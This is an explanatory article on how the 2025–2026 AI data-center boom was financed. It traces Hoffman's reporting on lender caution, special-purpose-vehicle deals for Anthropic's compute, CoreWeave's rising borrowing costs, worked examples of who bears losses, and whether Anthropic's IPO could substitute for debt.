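Hoffman's September 28 article had covered why a shortage would matter outside the industry. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned that oil shocks had left the world economy fragile and that the AI boom was hiding this. The conflict in the Middle East is a supply shock, because oil costs more and businesses produce less as a result. AI investment is a demand shock that raises growth, because companies are spending so much on chips, buildings and power equipment. The two can roughly cancel out in the growth figures, and Hoffman asked what would happen when one of them weakened. Georgieva's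 warning is hard to check because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without AI.

### From share prices to loan contracts

Hoffman was already uneasy in December 2025, but mostly about share prices and executives. She wrote in a Semafor opinion column that the AI bubble was "starting to leak". CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI, had together lost about 40% of their market value, or $400 billion, since mid-October. She thought investors had genuine questions about the spending and executives were making their doubts worse. Altman "got huffy" when a friendly investor asked how OpenAI would pay for $1.4 trillion of commitments. His finance chief, Sarah Friar, then suggested that the government should "backstop" AI investments, and Altman had to walk it back.

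Lenders were still eager that month. Fortune (2025) reported that some borrowers were asking to borrow more than the full cost of building a data center, in one case 150% of it.

In an opinion piece on September 24, 2026, *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026), Hoffman described AI projects as a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and payments that fall due when a builder reaches a milestone. If one element fails, backers and insurers can lose money. For example, a late power connection could delay a milestone and the payment the builder was counting on to service its loan.

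Two weeks later, in *Quinn Emanuel issues warning over data-center financing* (Hoffman, 2026), she reported that a 20-page memo from a law firm had become required reading on Wall Street. The memo, Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, dates from March and lists nine kinds of lawsuit that could come out of the data center boom. Its main concern is the gap between AI revenue, which was roughly $60 billion in 2025, and capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips), which was roughly $400 billion. Quinn Emanuel earns its fees from lawsuits and labeled the memo "Attorney Advertising", so the memo is useful for identifying what could go wrong but not for judging how likely it is. Still, bankers' interest in a seven-month-old legal memo suggests that they are worried, which fits Hoffman's account of their mood.

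### How the money gets from lender to data center

An AI company that cannot pay for a data center in cash can rent one instead. Investors set up a company, called a special purpose vehicle, solely for that project. It borrows from banks, insurers and private credit funds, which are investment funds that lend in place of banks. It buys or builds the data center and leases it to the AI company, whose rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. If the rent stops, the lenders can seize the building or the chips.

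Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of such debt behind the expansion of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The largest piece is $34.5 billion for a vehicle that buys computer systems built on Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits as a supplier when Anthropic installs more of these systems, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference.

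Another $15.2 billion or so pays for the buildings at five sites, where the chain is longer. At Lake Mariner in New York State, a former bitcoin miner called TeraWulf owns the buildings and leases them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic. Google has promised to step in if Fluidstack stops paying. The lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction, on Anthropic and Fluidstack to keep paying, and on Google to keep its promise. Hoffman compared this kind of arrangement to a Jenga tower.

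### Who loses if the tenant can't pay?

A hypothetical data center costs $10 billion. The owner puts in $2 billion and borrows the other $8 billion at 8%, repaid in five equal yearly payments of about $2 billion. Rent after running costs is $2.5 billion a year, or 1.25 times the loan payment. If that income falls by a quarter, to $1.875 billion, the owner is about $130 million short every year.

The owner loses money before the lenders do. Suppose the rent drops after two years, when the owner still owes about $5.2 billion. If the lenders seize the data center and sell it for $4 billion, the owner loses all of its $2 billion and the lenders lose $1.2 billion.

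The sale price would depend heavily on the chips, and nobody is sure how fast they lose value. Quinn Emanuel noted that CoreWeave was due to start repaying a $7.5 billion loan in January 2026, as the market value of the chips securing it was falling sharply. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins told The Information that older chips keep earning strong returns well beyond their expected lifespan, but CoreWeave can borrow more cheaply if lenders believe him.

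A guarantor changes who bears the loss. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying rent while all $34.5 billion of the debt was outstanding, and the computers sold for only $15 billion. The protected lenders, who are owed $30 billion, would receive all the proceeds, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion, well within its reported limit of $29 billion. The unprotected lenders would lose all $4.5 billion they had lent.

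Meta, the owner of Facebook, took on a similar risk for its own Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Meta owns 20% of the entity that holds the project's $27 billion of loans, and promised to pay investors up to $28 billion if the data center loses too much value. According to Quinn Emanuel, Meta described this promise only in footnotes to its annual report and recorded no liability for it.

Fortune reported that some of the risk ends up with people who have never heard of these projects, because insurers and pension funds buy parts of the debt. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* warned that AI infrastructure financing is much harder to observe than private credit lending to software companies, which many funds disclose. This makes reporting on individual deals more valuable.

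On October 13, Hoffman and her colleague Ellen DiMauro had an exclusive on one such deal, debt for a project in Norway that will supply Anthropic. In *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026), they treated the debt's high interest rates and a credit-rating provision as signs that lenders were skittish. Volta was less than a year old. It had a six-year, $10 billion contract with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*, but was leasing the site from the bitcoin miner Bitdeer for sixteen years, according to The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (2026). Unless Anthropic renews, Volta will have to find another customer for the last ten years of the lease.

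The Volta deal is good evidence of what a startup had to pay in October 2026, but weaker evidence about the market as a whole, because lenders would have been cautious about such a young company in any year.

### Is money scarcer than chips or power?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $381 billion on capital projects in 2025, by Quinn Emanuel's count. The four largest cloud companies were due to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI's power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks*. AI companies' revenue is growing quickly but is much smaller. Epoch AI put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's at more than $25 billion in February. The latest figures for the two companies add up to about a tenth of the cloud companies' spending for the year.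 The comparison is rough, because data centers earn money for years and have other customers, but it shows why builders need outside money.

That money became harder to get in the autumn. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June and only $23 billion in September. A single deal can be worth more than $30 billion, so two monthly totals may exaggerate the fall. But borrowing costs also rose. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on the safest data center bonds went from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7% in November.

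Riskier borrowers faced much higher rates. *Adding It Up*, by the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 traded at a yield of about 15% in the week of Hoffman's article. At that rate, the hypothetical $8 billion loan would cost almost $2.4 billion a year, barely less than the full rent of $2.5 billion. On the day her article ran, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which owns CoreWeave shares, said of CoreWeave that "their cost of capital is actually decreasing". But Cape Fear Advisors found from CoreWeave's filings that the company's newer loans cost more than its earlier ones.

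Other journalists soon reached similar conclusions. The next day, Mills (2026) wrote in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* that Wall Street seemed to be reaching its limit on AI. In early November, Ma (2026) reported in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* on the worry that there might not be enough capital for everyone's plans.

Doubts about AI were not the only cause of the squeeze. Weber, Sriram and Renbarger (2026), in *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders*, attribute much of CoreWeave's trouble to rising interest rates, which make all borrowing more expensive. AI may have contributed to the rise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* discussed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's suggestion that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds, after government debt yields had climbed.

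The best case against Hoffman's thesis came from Epoch AI, which concluded in August, two months before her article, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Investors had lent Anthropic's suppliers nearly $50 billion for a program Anthropic had announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's conclusion depended on established companies such as Google and Broadcom being willing to carry part of the risk, and it predates the autumn slump.

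That condition mattered a great deal by the end of the year. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that lenders were still making big loans, but charged about 7% on a CoreWeave loan backed by a contract with Meta and 12.3% to 16.9% on loans to Fermi, a developer that put up its own turbines and equipment as security. Robbins told The Information that markets "will always have money" for data centers with investment-grade contracts, meaning contracts with customers that rating agencies consider safe. But the leading AI labs don't count as investment-grade under two CoreWeave loan agreements that Cape Fear Advisors examined. The agreements cap lending at 90 cents on the dollar against an investment-grade customer's contract and 75 cents against anyone else's, so CoreWeave has to find two and a half times as much money elsewhere when its customer is an AI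 lab.

Hoffman's headline is about right for companies like CoreWeave, because money is tight for builders with no rich company behind them, but it is too sweeping for companies like Meta.

Chips and power can be in short supply when money is available. In April, Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that AI labs feared they had bought too little computing, because they had underestimated demand or failed to secure enough energy, chips or data center leases. By August The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, called electricity the binding constraint. It also reported that the scramble for power was leading builders to seek billions in financing commitments from banks. A builder that can't borrow may therefore lose its place in the queue for electricity, and its lack of money can be mistaken for a shortage of power.

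The labs in Albergotti's reporting were describing demand in the spring, and by autumn there were some signs of slower growth. Weber and colleagues cited data from the payments company Ramp showing that business spending on AI was leveling out. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in the third quarter, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*, and Anthropic's executives tried to reassure major investors in October. If demand stalled, AI companies would need fewer new data centers but would still owe rent on the ones they had already agreed to lease.

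### Can shareholders replace the lenders?

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported on October 26 that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure when it filed to list on the stock market. This figure is more reliable than most in Hoffman's AI coverage, because a company can be sued for false statements in such a filing. The total is almost nine times Anthropic's annualized revenue in May, though the payments are due in the future and the revenue was growing fast.

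Anthropic's listing is some evidence against the idea that money was running out. Two days before trading began, Barmann (2026) called it "just about the worst time for the AI industry in recent memory" in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*. Anthropic still raised more than $100 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). It sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78.

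Shareholders and lenders can look at the same company and sensibly disagree. If Anthropic's value doubles, its shareholders double their money, while a lender at 8% still gets 8%. If Anthropic fails, both may lose nearly everything. A lender therefore cares much more about the chance of failure than about the size of any success. The new money makes Anthropic a safer tenant, but it would cover only about a quarter of the leases.

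Some AI companies could not raise money on the stock market that autumn. Firmus, a data center operator backed by Nvidia, withdrew a planned $5 billion listing in Australia on October 8, according to an earlier issue of Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026). OpenAI's listing had slipped to 2027, and the company was reportedly raising at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime.
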